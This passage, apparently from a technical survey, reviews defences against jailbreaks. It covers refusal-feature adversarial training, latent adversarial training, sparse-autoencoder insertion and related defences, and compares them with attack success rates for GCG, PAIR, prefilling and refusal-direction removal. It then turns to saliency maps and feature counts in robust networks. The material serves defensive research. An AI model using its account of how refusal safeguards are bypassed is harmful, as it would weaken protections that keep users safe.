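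The gains also differed between demographic groups. For BERT on Jigsaw, accuracy on attacked texts rose by 49.7 points for comments about Black people, 57.5 for those about White people and 90.0 for those about Hindus, although the last figure comes from fewer than 30 examples. On ToxiGen, the gains were largest for Native Americans, at 40.6 points with BERT and 43.2 with RoBERTa, and smallest for Chinese people and people with disabilities. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the gaps to bias encoded in individual heads. On Jigsaw, however, a group's gain would also be smaller if more of its attacked comments were toxic.

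### When the sensitive head does the work

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the attention head that reacts most to an attack should be kept. Their model has only 1,218 parameters and two heads, and its task depends on finding a repeated token. Removing either head left clean accuracy at 100%. A common pruning rule would remove Head 0, because its gradient was about 50,000 times smaller than Head 1's.

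Zhang and colleagues calculated how far each head's attention could shift for any input within a distance ε of the original. At ε = 0.02, they could prove that the most-attended token would stay the same in 97% of cases for Head 1 but only 72% for Head 0. A PGD attack at ε = 0.05 changed that token in 5.0% of positions for Head 1 and 18.3% for Head 0.

Removing Head 0 lowered accuracy under attack to 90% at ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, while removing Head 1 kept it at 100%, even though the earlier figures make Head 0 look like the fragile part. A head's attention has to move when the input changes to find the repeated token, and Head 1 was stable because it was doing very little.

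Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% when keeping the responsive head and 78.5% when using the gradient rule. The two rules chose different heads in eight of the runs. Every accuracy given for a single model is a multiple of 10%, so each test may have used only ten inputs. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a minimal proof of concept and leave open whether it applies to large models. Furniturewala and Zubiaga instead select heads by what happens to attacked texts when a head is turned off, but on Jigsaw this rule also selected heads that the classifier needed.

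### Training a model to refuse without its refusal feature

Switching off a component also removes any useful function it has. An alternative is to disturb the component during training so that the model learns to rely on it less. Researchers have tried this with refusal in chat models. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, started from earlier evidence that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. They estimated this refusal feature in each layer as

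r = (average h over harmful requests) − (average h over harmless requests)

where h is the layer's activation vector at the last token of the request. Suppose harmful requests average 8 along this direction and harmless ones average 2. If something moves a harmful request from 8 to 2, the request looks harmless to later layers, at least by this measure.

Four kinds of text attack shifted the activations in roughly that way. When Yu and colleagues held the feature at its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks lost almost all their effect. Their training method, ReFAT, therefore removes the feature from some harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse anyway. The loss, averaged over the training data, is

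−p · log P(refusal | harmful request, r removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

Here p is the probability of removing the feature. The last term preserves ordinary helpfulness. Because the model changes as it learns, Yu and colleagues recalculated r every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The finished model runs without intervention.

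The method needs little compute because it doesn't search for an attack. Each training step takes the equivalent of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 2,566 forward and six backward passes for R2D2, which trains on optimised text attacks. The paper reports a 1,700-fold reduction, but its counts give about 1,000-fold when both forward and backward passes are included.

### Latent adversarial training

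Latent adversarial training searches for the most harmful change to the activations instead of assuming one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version, in which the attacker aims for a particular harmful answer:

attacker: choose δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε to minimise L(g(h + δ), harmful answer)

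trainer: choose the model's parameters to minimise L(g(h + δ), refusal)

The vector h holds the activations for the request, and g is the rest of the model. The jailbreak trials attacked four layers at once and used an extra penalty or ordinary conversations to preserve normal behaviour.

Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with the Llama 3 8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. MMLU consists of exam questions, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of ten. The next column shows the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered, and the last three show attack success rates.

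| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG | PAIR | Refusal feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9% | 7.24 | 97.2% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Refusal examples only | 65.0% | 6.85 | 96.4% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 63.8% | 6.54 | 98.0% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 65.2% | 6.98 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

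ReFAT lowered MMLU scores by 0.7 points and MT-Bench scores by 0.26, smaller drops than training on refusal examples alone caused. On Mistral 7B, it reduced GCG's success rate from 63.5% to 16.6%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 92.4% to 88.4%. Training on refusal examples alone reduced that share by the same amount, so removing the refusal feature during training probably did not add to over-refusal.

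Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B help separate the effect of adversarial training from that of ordinary refusal training. Prefilling is another kind of jailbreak.

| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 1) | Harmless requests answered | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 0.839 | 100% | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 0.836 | 100% | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
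| With adversarial training | 61.3% | 0.829 | 99.8% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% |

Refusal training accounted for most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling, without lowering the MMLU score. The adversarial stage reduced the number of attacks that still succeeded, especially under PAIR, but lowered MMLU by 2.6 points. Because this stage also included attacks on the input embeddings, the comparison does not isolate the effect of attacking later layers. The whole procedure used nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as much on Llama 2.

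The attacks in these tests vary in strength. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks succeeded against the original Llama 3 in 2.1% and 7.1% of cases, compared with 10.4% for the plain harmful requests. Low success rates for those two attacks after training are therefore weak evidence of robustness. Removing the refusal feature is a stronger attack, but ReFAT trains the model on that same change. GCG could still break the trained model, often with prompts that moved the conversation into another language or informal English. Yu and colleagues had calculated the feature from English instructions and suggest using more varied ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also found working jailbreaks by hand.

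*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that latent adversarial training concentrates a model's representation of refusal mainly in two directions, rather than spreading it out as researchers had expected. The trained model better resisted attacks that used refusal directions taken from other models, but became more vulnerable to the removal of its own. Concentrating a feature makes it easier for researchers to find and for attackers to remove.

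The wording of the training data may affect this concentration. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and linked its fragile refusal direction to refusals that kept opening the same way. Varied openings could spread training's changes over more directions, which made refusal harder to remove.

### Creating training attacks with part of the network

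The search for δ makes latent adversarial training expensive. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight steps of PGD take about two-thirds of the computation. They worked with language models turned into classifiers, using the loss

L(x, y) + λ × max over allowed h̃ of L(h̃, y)

where h̃ is an altered version of the activations in one layer. They ran the inner search on a smaller copy of the model, then applied the resulting h̃ to the full model to train it. The copy leaves out a quarter of the neurons in the feedforward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. To decide which neurons to keep, they gave each one the score

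s = Σ |a × ∂L/∂a|

where a is the neuron's activation and the sum runs over the tokens of a small set of clean examples. A neuron scores highly if it is active and the loss is sensitive to it. To save further computation and memory, He and colleagues froze the model and trained only a small correction to the activations of one layer.

These are the results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative:

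| Model | Method | Clean accuracy | GCG success | Trillion operations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full latent training | 95% | 2% | 167.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Smaller copy | 98% | 15% | 139.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Full latent training | 95% | 10% | 66.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Smaller copy | 98% | 26% | 39.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Full latent training | 96% | 14% | 28.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Smaller copy | 94% | 33% | 19.6 |

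The average saving was 29.6%, ranging from 16% for Llama to 41% for Qwen. GCG succeeded much more often than it did after full latent training, but its success rate was still far below the 97% to 99% it reached against undefended models. Clean accuracy was three points higher on two models and two points lower on the third.

The choice of which neurons to remove made a large difference. When He and colleagues created the training attacks on a complete copy of Pythia, GCG succeeded in 26% of cases. It succeeded in 33% when they removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the copy's neurons, but in 95% when they removed a random quarter, almost as often as with no defence. Removing half of the neurons raised GCG's success rate to 89%, even with the best selection rule.

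He et al. call the smaller copy circuit-guided, but they did not work out what the retained neurons compute. They also ran their GCG attack for only ten rounds on 100 examples, and they acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks would be valuable. On a password-matching task with very short inputs, GCG succeeded in 52% of cases against their method, 88% against full latent training and only 4% against R2D2, which trains on text attacks. Robustness to changes in activations may therefore transfer poorly to text attacks when the attacker can add almost as much text as the original input contains.

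### Passing activations through a sparse autoencoder

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, changed a finished model by inserting an SAE into one of its layers. The SAE replaces the layer's activations h with its reconstruction of them:

ĥ = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec

Later layers receive only ĥ. The model's own weights stay the same, and attackers can still calculate gradients through the SAE.

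The median success rate across six models fell from 55.0% to 19.05% under GCG and from 19.35% to 9.7% under BEAST, when Saiyed and colleagues aimed each attack at the model they were testing. The individual GCG results are less uniform:

| Model | Original: no attack | Original: GCG | With SAE: no attack | With SAE: attack made for the original | With SAE: attack made for the SAE model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
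| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

For both Llama models with an SAE, the attack aimed directly at the model succeeded less often than the plain harmful request or an attack made for the original model. A direct attack has more information than either, so these results suggest that the search was failing. If an attacker used whichever option works best for each model, the median success rate would be 25.0%, compared with 53.2% for the original models in the same table. The SAE still seems to help, but by less than in the headline figures.

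BEAST was a weak attack on the original models, succeeding less often than the plain request on four of the six. On Llama 3 8B, inserting the SAE raised BEAST's success rate from 12.4% to 17.0%.

Saiyed and colleagues argue that gradient masking cannot explain the gains because gradients pass through the SAE, but fully differentiable networks can still defeat a gradient attack. With the SAE in place, GCG's gradients pointed in more similar directions from step to step and its final loss was higher, which may mean that the search was getting stuck. The standard 500 steps also seem to have been too few. When they tripled the number of steps, the success rate of suffixes made for the SAE version of Llama rose from 24% to 64% against the original model. They report only transferred attacks from this test, so it does not show whether the longer search also broke the SAE model.

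Sparser codes gave more protection. In Gemma 2 9B, attacks made for the original model succeeded in 0.9% of cases when the SAE used about 11 units at a time, and in 21.2% when it used about 310. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 0.5% with 32 units to 2.3% with 256. These tests also used only transferred attacks.

The SAE's layer also affected how often attacks succeeded. In Gemma 2 9B, the transferred attacks succeeded in 0.9% of cases with the SAE in layer 5, 13.9% in layer 20 and 51.4% in layer 35. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate was 31.6% at layer 3, zero at layer 7 and 59.6% at layer 23, slightly above the 58.8% without an SAE. Saiyed and colleagues say that SAEs in early layers protect best but disturb ordinary behaviour, while those in intermediate layers offer a better balance.

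They tested ordinary behaviour only on harmful requests without an attack. With the SAE in layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, the model gave harmful answers to 12.2% of these requests. They did not report MMLU, MT-Bench or any other standard test of usefulness, so the SAE may reduce harmful answers by making all answers worse. Very sparse codes usually reconstruct activations less accurately, so the settings that gave the most protection may also have done the most damage.

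Tests with existing jailbreak prompts fit this explanation. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 23.2% to 16.0% under the HarmBench classifier, and from 44.8% to 41.4% under the WildGuard classifier. But the share of answers without a recognised refusal phrase hardly changed, from 96.0% to 96.9%, so the models were not refusing more often. Their answers may have become less harmful because they were less coherent or less useful.

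Saiyed and colleagues also claim that successful attacks share a set of SAE features, which would explain why attacks transfer between models. The features activated by different attack suffixes had an average overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.09 between attack suffixes and random text. The attacks clearly differ from random text, but they are hardly more alike than random texts, which overlapped with one another by 0.33. SAE features can also change when the input changes slightly, which makes such overlaps harder to interpret.

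### How strong the text attacks were

Text attacks change whole words, so finding the strongest one is a hard search problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Nicholas Carlini's observation that it is unclear how to check whether a model resists all text jailbreaks.

Many defences are also tested only on fixed prompts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) identifies layers that seem susceptible to jailbreaks and bypasses them while the model runs. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94 of 100 benign prompts. Bypassing only attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 92 benign prompts. These results show that the intervention can be selective, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows which layers the model will bypass.

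*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks could overcome several defences that relied on training against known attacks. A better evaluation trains a new attacker for each defended model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this and also tests against fixed templates. On the templates alone, its activation-based training reduced attack success from 62.6% to zero for Qwen3 8B and from 73.5% to 11.2% for Gemma 4 E4B.

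## Measurements of gradients and human understanding in robust models

Most trials on language models measured attack success and ordinary performance, and few tested whether the hardened models had become easier to understand. Researchers have studied that question mainly on image classifiers, where people can view an input gradient as a saliency map.

### The early observations

In the paper with their bound on robust accuracy, Tsipras and colleagues also reported that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks were "significantly more human-aligned" and tended to follow the object in the image.

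Etmann and colleagues (2019) found that robust networks' gradients also line up more closely with the image itself. The link is exact for a linear classifier with score w · x and no added constant. The shortest ℓ2 change that flips its prediction has length

|w · x| / ‖w‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the weights. For images of a given length, a more robust classifier must therefore have weights that look more like the image (or its negative). In a deep network the relation is only approximate.

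Engstrom and colleagues (2019) obtained recognisable pictures from robust networks by feature visualisation, which finds inputs that strongly activate a unit. Allen-Zhu and Li later used the same method. Another group found readable gradients in networks made robust with random noise, so the effect does not depend on training against PGD.

These reports relied largely on looking at pictures. Later work tried to explain what people were seeing, and to measure it.

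### Why the maps become sparse

A saliency map can look clean because most of its pixels are dark. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (October 2026), Lunk and colleagues offered a proof of why adversarial training should produce such maps.

Suppose a classifier's output f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the label y is 0 or 1, and the loss is |f(x) − y|. For an image labelled 0, the loss is simply f(x), and the attacker looks for the highest output within the budget:

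attacked loss = f(x) + [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of f(x + δ) − f(x)]

The same reasoning applies in reverse to images labelled 1. Adversarial training is then ordinary training plus a penalty on how far the output can move within the perturbation budget ε. Dividing this penalty by ε and averaging it over the data gives a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes. As ε shrinks, this quantity approaches the average dual norm of the input gradient. For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm.

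An ℓ1 penalty favours sparse gradients. Suppose two weights must satisfy 3w₁ + 2w₂ = 6. The solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm uses both weights, at about 1.38 and 0.92. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm sets w₁ to 2 and w₂ to 0, because w₁ has the larger coefficient, so shifting weight from w₂ to w₁ always lowers the sum of the two weights.

The theorem applies as the numbers of training images and neurons grow without bound while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero together. In this limit, adversarially trained networks approach a classifier that, among all those with the lowest possible loss on the data, minimises the average gradient norm plus a measure of complexity. In a two-dimensional example with a region where both labels were equally likely, ordinary training drew a winding boundary through that region. Adversarial training drew one that ran mostly parallel to the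 axes, and on those stretches the gradient has only one non-zero entry.

The proof covers two-class networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The objective in the proof matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses, which do not include the usual cross-entropy. A budget of 8/255 is also too large to count as vanishing.

Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity on a scale that ignores the gradient's overall size:

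Hoyer sparsity = (√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

The sparsity measure is 0 if all d entries of the gradient have the same magnitude and 1 if only one is non-zero. For networks with one hidden layer that distinguished frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the theorem's objective. The two higher values are still low, since 3,072 independent draws from a Gaussian distribution would score about 0.21. A histogram for larger ImageNet networks similarly shows many gradient entries close to zero but very few exactly zero.

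A control experiment supports the proposed cause. Training against ℓ2 attacks lowered the gradient's ℓ1 norm but did not increase its Hoyer sparsity. This was expected, because the dual of the ℓ2 norm does not favour sparse gradients. Weight decay alone also had very little effect.

### Where the gradient points

Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks also have readable gradients, so sparsity cannot be the whole explanation. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* proposes another explanation, based on the gradient's direction. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. The paper treats that part as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An image remains plausible as it moves along this surface, but moving off it adds something not found in photographs.

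At any image, the gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. For small random noise, the linear approximation gives

(average squared change from off-surface noise) / (average squared change from all noise) = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

If the part of the gradient along the surface has length 3 and the off-surface part has length 4, off-surface noise accounts for 64% of the total (4²/(3² + 4²)). If the off-surface part shrinks to 1, the share falls to 10%. A network that mostly ignores off-surface noise must therefore have a gradient that points almost along the surface, and such a gradient looks like a plausible change to the picture.

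A gradient penalty applies to both parts of the gradient, but the classification loss counteracts it mainly along the surface. The training images lie on the surface, so the network needs some sensitivity along it to tell the classes apart. Reducing sensitivity in other directions does not worsen its classification of those images. A moderate penalty should therefore remove mostly the off-surface part, while a stronger one also removes sensitivity needed for classification.

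Tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed this behaviour. The researchers estimated the surface with a network that compresses and reconstructs images, then compared the classifier's gradients with those of a diffusion model. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. Past a certain point, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. This explains why perceptual alignment peaks at intermediate robustness. Gradient penalties, adversarial training and smoothing with random noise all produced the same pattern.

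The theory also predicts that gradients concentrate on the informative parts of an image. To test this, the researchers added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

The evidence for this account is mainly experimental, because nobody has proved that robust training must shrink the off-surface part first. The perceptual measure was also a computed similarity score rather than a human judgement. The account is also hard to combine with the sparsity theorem, which assumes that the data fill a region of pixel space. Each may be partly right, but photographs cannot satisfy both sets of assumptions.

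### Whether a clean map is a faithful one

A map can be easy to read and still misdescribe the network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed how simply this can happen. Take any function g of the input and add it to the score of every class. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, cancels it:

e^(f_k + g) / Σ e^(f_j + g) = e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_j)

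Adding the same function g of the input to every class score leaves every prediction and the loss on every input unchanged, whether or not the input has been attacked. But it changes the gradient of each score by ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function. Suppose raising one pixel increases the "cat" score at a rate of 2 and the "dog" score at a rate of 0.5. If g increases at a rate of 50 with that pixel, the rates become 52 and 50.5. A gradient map of the "cat" score now shows the pixel as very important, although the difference between the scores, which decides the prediction, still changes at a rate of 1.5.

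*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applied the trick to VGG19, an image classifier. Heatmaps computed before the softmax, which were meant to locate a football, highlighted the upper left corner of the image instead, while heatmaps computed after the softmax did not change.

Using probabilities or differences between scores avoids this problem, but Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can change its gradient without changing the loss much. For example, adding a sine wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10.

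There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce either distortion, so these examples show only what is possible. However, an observation by Lunk and colleagues suggests that the concern is not purely theoretical. When they computed maps for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a picture of a hummingbird, adversarially trained networks also produced sparse, structured maps for these wrong answers. This could be caused by a component shared by all the class scores or by overlap between the classes. In either case, a sparse, structured map is weak evidence that the highlighted pixels explain the chosen class.

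Srinivas and Fleuret argue that score gradients partly describe what images of a class look like, rather than how the network separates classes. In one experiment, they used maps to find the least relevant pixels in CIFAR-100 images, replaced those pixels with the average colour and measured an ordinary network's accuracy. Maps from a network trained with a gradient penalty identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. A map from one network can therefore pass a deletion test on another, perhaps because both rely on the object, so passing does not prove that a map describes the network it came from. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against explanations based on score gradients. If people must use them, they recommend training the network with a gradient penalty or training it to model the data better.

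Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, are more optimistic. "Normal" here has its geometric meaning of perpendicular. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it gives the direction that matters for the prediction. A ReLU network has a boundary made of many flat pieces, and the gradient at an image may be perpendicular to the extension of a piece that ends before it comes anywhere near the image. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, its error as a description of the nearest boundary is at most

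λ × (distance to that boundary)

Robust training tends to make gradients change more slowly, which lowers λ. It also moves the boundary further away, which loosens the bound, so the net effect needs measuring. On ImageNet, the average distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest boundary found was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 0.41 after ℓ2 adversarial training, and 1.61 to 2.25 after ℓ∞ training. On CIFAR-10, the distance fell from 59.9 to 1.23.

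Part of that fall may reflect gradient size. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so a distance of 59.9 means the gradients were not scaled to unit length. Robust networks usually have smaller gradients, and shrinking two vectors brings them closer even if the angle between them stays the same. Comparing the angles would be a fairer test.

Wang and colleagues also checked 1,500 images in which people had drawn a box around the object. The share of the saliency map's total weight inside the box rose from 47% for the ordinary network to 60% for the ℓ2-trained one. Another score, based on the overlap between the box and the positive pixels, stayed at 0.33. The increase in the first measure could mean that the robust network relies more on the object, or that its map describes its behaviour more accurately. If a network relies on the background, the weight in a faithful map should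 fall outside the box.

### How people rate the maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps from three networks. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one combined adversarial training with a layer that slightly blurs the network's internal activations. Each student rated 60 maps, for 20 images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), without knowing which network had produced them. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that they trusted the classification because of it.

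| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (out of 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Faithfulness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Clean accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
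| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The faithfulness score measures how much performance drops when the researchers remove the pixels that the map ranks highest. It barely changed, while both human ratings rose by about one point. Trust rose even though the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many errors on clean images. That trust would be more justified on attacked CIFAR-10 images, where robust accuracy rose from 4.8% to 54.3%, but the students rated maps and did not estimate accuracy under attack.

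The students preferred the robust maps, although their average ratings were close to the neutral midpoint of 3. Some described the maps from plain adversarial training as "sharper but incomplete". The students did not have to predict what the network would do with a new image, which would test understanding more directly. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's small experiment, people judged the network's errors but did not predict its behaviour either.

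Bhusal and colleagues also report a drawback of adversarial training. It made maps change less in response to noise added to the image, but more relative to changes in the class scores. On CIFAR-10, this second measure of instability rose from 2.33 to 2.55, and blurring reduced it only to 2.54. The rise may be partly an artefact, because robust training makes the scores change less, and dividing by a smaller change gives a larger ratio even if the maps are no less stable.

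People's sense that they understand a network can differ from how well they understand it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, collecting about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Participants studied examples of what activates one of a model's internal features. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence.

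The study covered six vision transformers. Two had ordinary supervised training, and four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many later uses:

| Model | Clicking score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
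| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Participants in Colin and colleagues' study were most confident about DINOv2, the model on which they clicked least accurately and agreed least. The ratings that Bhusal and colleagues collected could be misleading in the same way. Colin and colleagues do not describe any of their six models as adversarially trained, so their study gives no direct evidence about robust models. However, their tasks could be used to test one.

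Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test, in which people see example images for a feature and choose which of two new images activates it. When the examples were replaced with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The ResNet had scored higher in the original test, 83% against 80%, but the transformer scored higher after these baselines were subtracted. A comparison of robust and ordinary networks would need the same correction.

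### Human-like vision and other kinds of data

If robust networks use the features people use, networks that resemble human vision might also be more robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop paper by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, compared 144 image models on 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from the visual cortex, some compare its behaviour with people's, and the rest measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted images. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.25/255, average similarity to the brain explained 9% of the variation in robust accuracy, and average similarity to human behaviour explained 6%. At 1/255 these figures fell to 3% and zero, and neither relationship was statistically significant.

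The decline may partly reflect the choice of models. Ordinary ImageNet networks can lose all their accuracy at 1/255, as the ordinary Swin Transformer did, and if most models score near zero, there is little variation to explain. Some benchmarks, especially those for texture, predicted robustness better than the averages did, but with 105 benchmarks a few would probably do so by chance. The study also left out seven models from the VOneNet family, whose front end is modelled on the visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. Hoak and colleagues suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated these models' robustness.

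A model could also resemble human vision without being understandable to people. For example, it could make the same mistakes as a person for reasons nobody can work out from its activations.

Almost all of this evidence comes from images, where small changes to pixel values are a reasonable stand-in for changes that people do not notice. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, warns that in other kinds of data, robust features do not match patterns people can perceive in the same way, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. This warning is a short passage in a position paper and does not come from a new experiment, but the manifold account gives a reason to take it seriously. Even if robust training made a gradient point towards plausible changes in a medical record or a sound wave, a person reading the raw numbers might not recognise them.

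## Measurements of features and circuits in robust models

A network with clear saliency maps can still have internal workings that are hard to analyse, so some researchers have compared the internals of robust and ordinary networks. They estimate how many features each network represents and how large a circuit must be to reproduce one of its behaviours.

### Counting effective features

Gorton and Lewis judged superposition by how accurately SAEs reconstructed a network's activations. Bereska and colleagues count features instead. They train an SAE on a layer and add up each unit's activation over many inputs. Each unit then has a share of the total:

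pᵢ = (total activation of unit i) / (total activation of all units)

The number of effective features, F, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer, N, gives their measure of superposition, ψ:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

ψ = F / N

Take a layer of two neurons whose SAE has four units. If the units are equally active, each share is 0.25, so F is 4 and ψ is 2. If one unit has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, then

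F = exp(0.250 + 3 × 0.230) ≈ 2.56

and ψ is about 1.28. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, F is 1.18 and ψ is 0.59.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so they treat a ψ above 1 as superposition. But features can also overlap when ψ is below 1, as in the last case, where four directions in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles. This is possible because F depends on how evenly the layer uses its features, not on the angles between them.

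In 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons, the values of ψ obtained through SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights. The older measure, features per dimension, gave values on the wrong scale when Bereska and colleagues applied it to SAE weights. Multiplying all the weights by a constant also changes this older measure, so adversarial training could lower it just by shrinking the weights. This may be a weakness of the toy experiments that used it, although Elimadi also counted the features whose directions had shrunk almost to nothing.

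### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce the number of effective features in every case. Bereska and colleagues tested this on small fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and on ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes, network width and the strength of the training attack.

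Adversarial training cut the number of effective features in the small networks by up to 60% on ten-class tasks but raised it up to twofold on two-class tasks. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even on ten-class tasks.

Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes. In the scarcity regime, the task is hard for a network of that size, which can become robust only by losing features. In the abundance regime, the network has spare capacity and adds features that help it withstand attacks. The toy models of Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, fit the scarcity regime.

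ResNet-18 showed both effects in the same network on the same task, which makes it harder to classify. Early layers lost up to half of their effective features, middle layers stayed about the same, and deep layers gained up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers process fine detail that attackers can easily exploit, while deep layers can safely add features. When they cut the network to a quarter of its width, the expansion in the deep layers disappeared. This is evidence that capacity plays a role, but the trend for ResNet-18 is based on only four widths.

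Some results fit neither regime. On three-class tasks, moderate adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them. Fully connected networks sometimes had fewer effective features with two classes than with three.

The abundance regime, in which robust networks gain features, is harder to reconcile with the idea that robust networks are easier to read because they have fewer features. If that idea is right, the networks that gained features should be no easier to read than ordinary ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that richer features, closer to those people use, may replace uninterpretable shortcuts, but they did not measure interpretability.

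A lower feature count also does not guarantee that a network is easier to interpret. In another of their experiments, dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, cut the number of effective features by up to half and reduced accuracy. They attribute the lower count to the network copying each feature across several neurons, so that the feature survives when some are switched off. The layer then represents fewer features, but single neurons may be harder to interpret.

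### Limits of SAE-based counts

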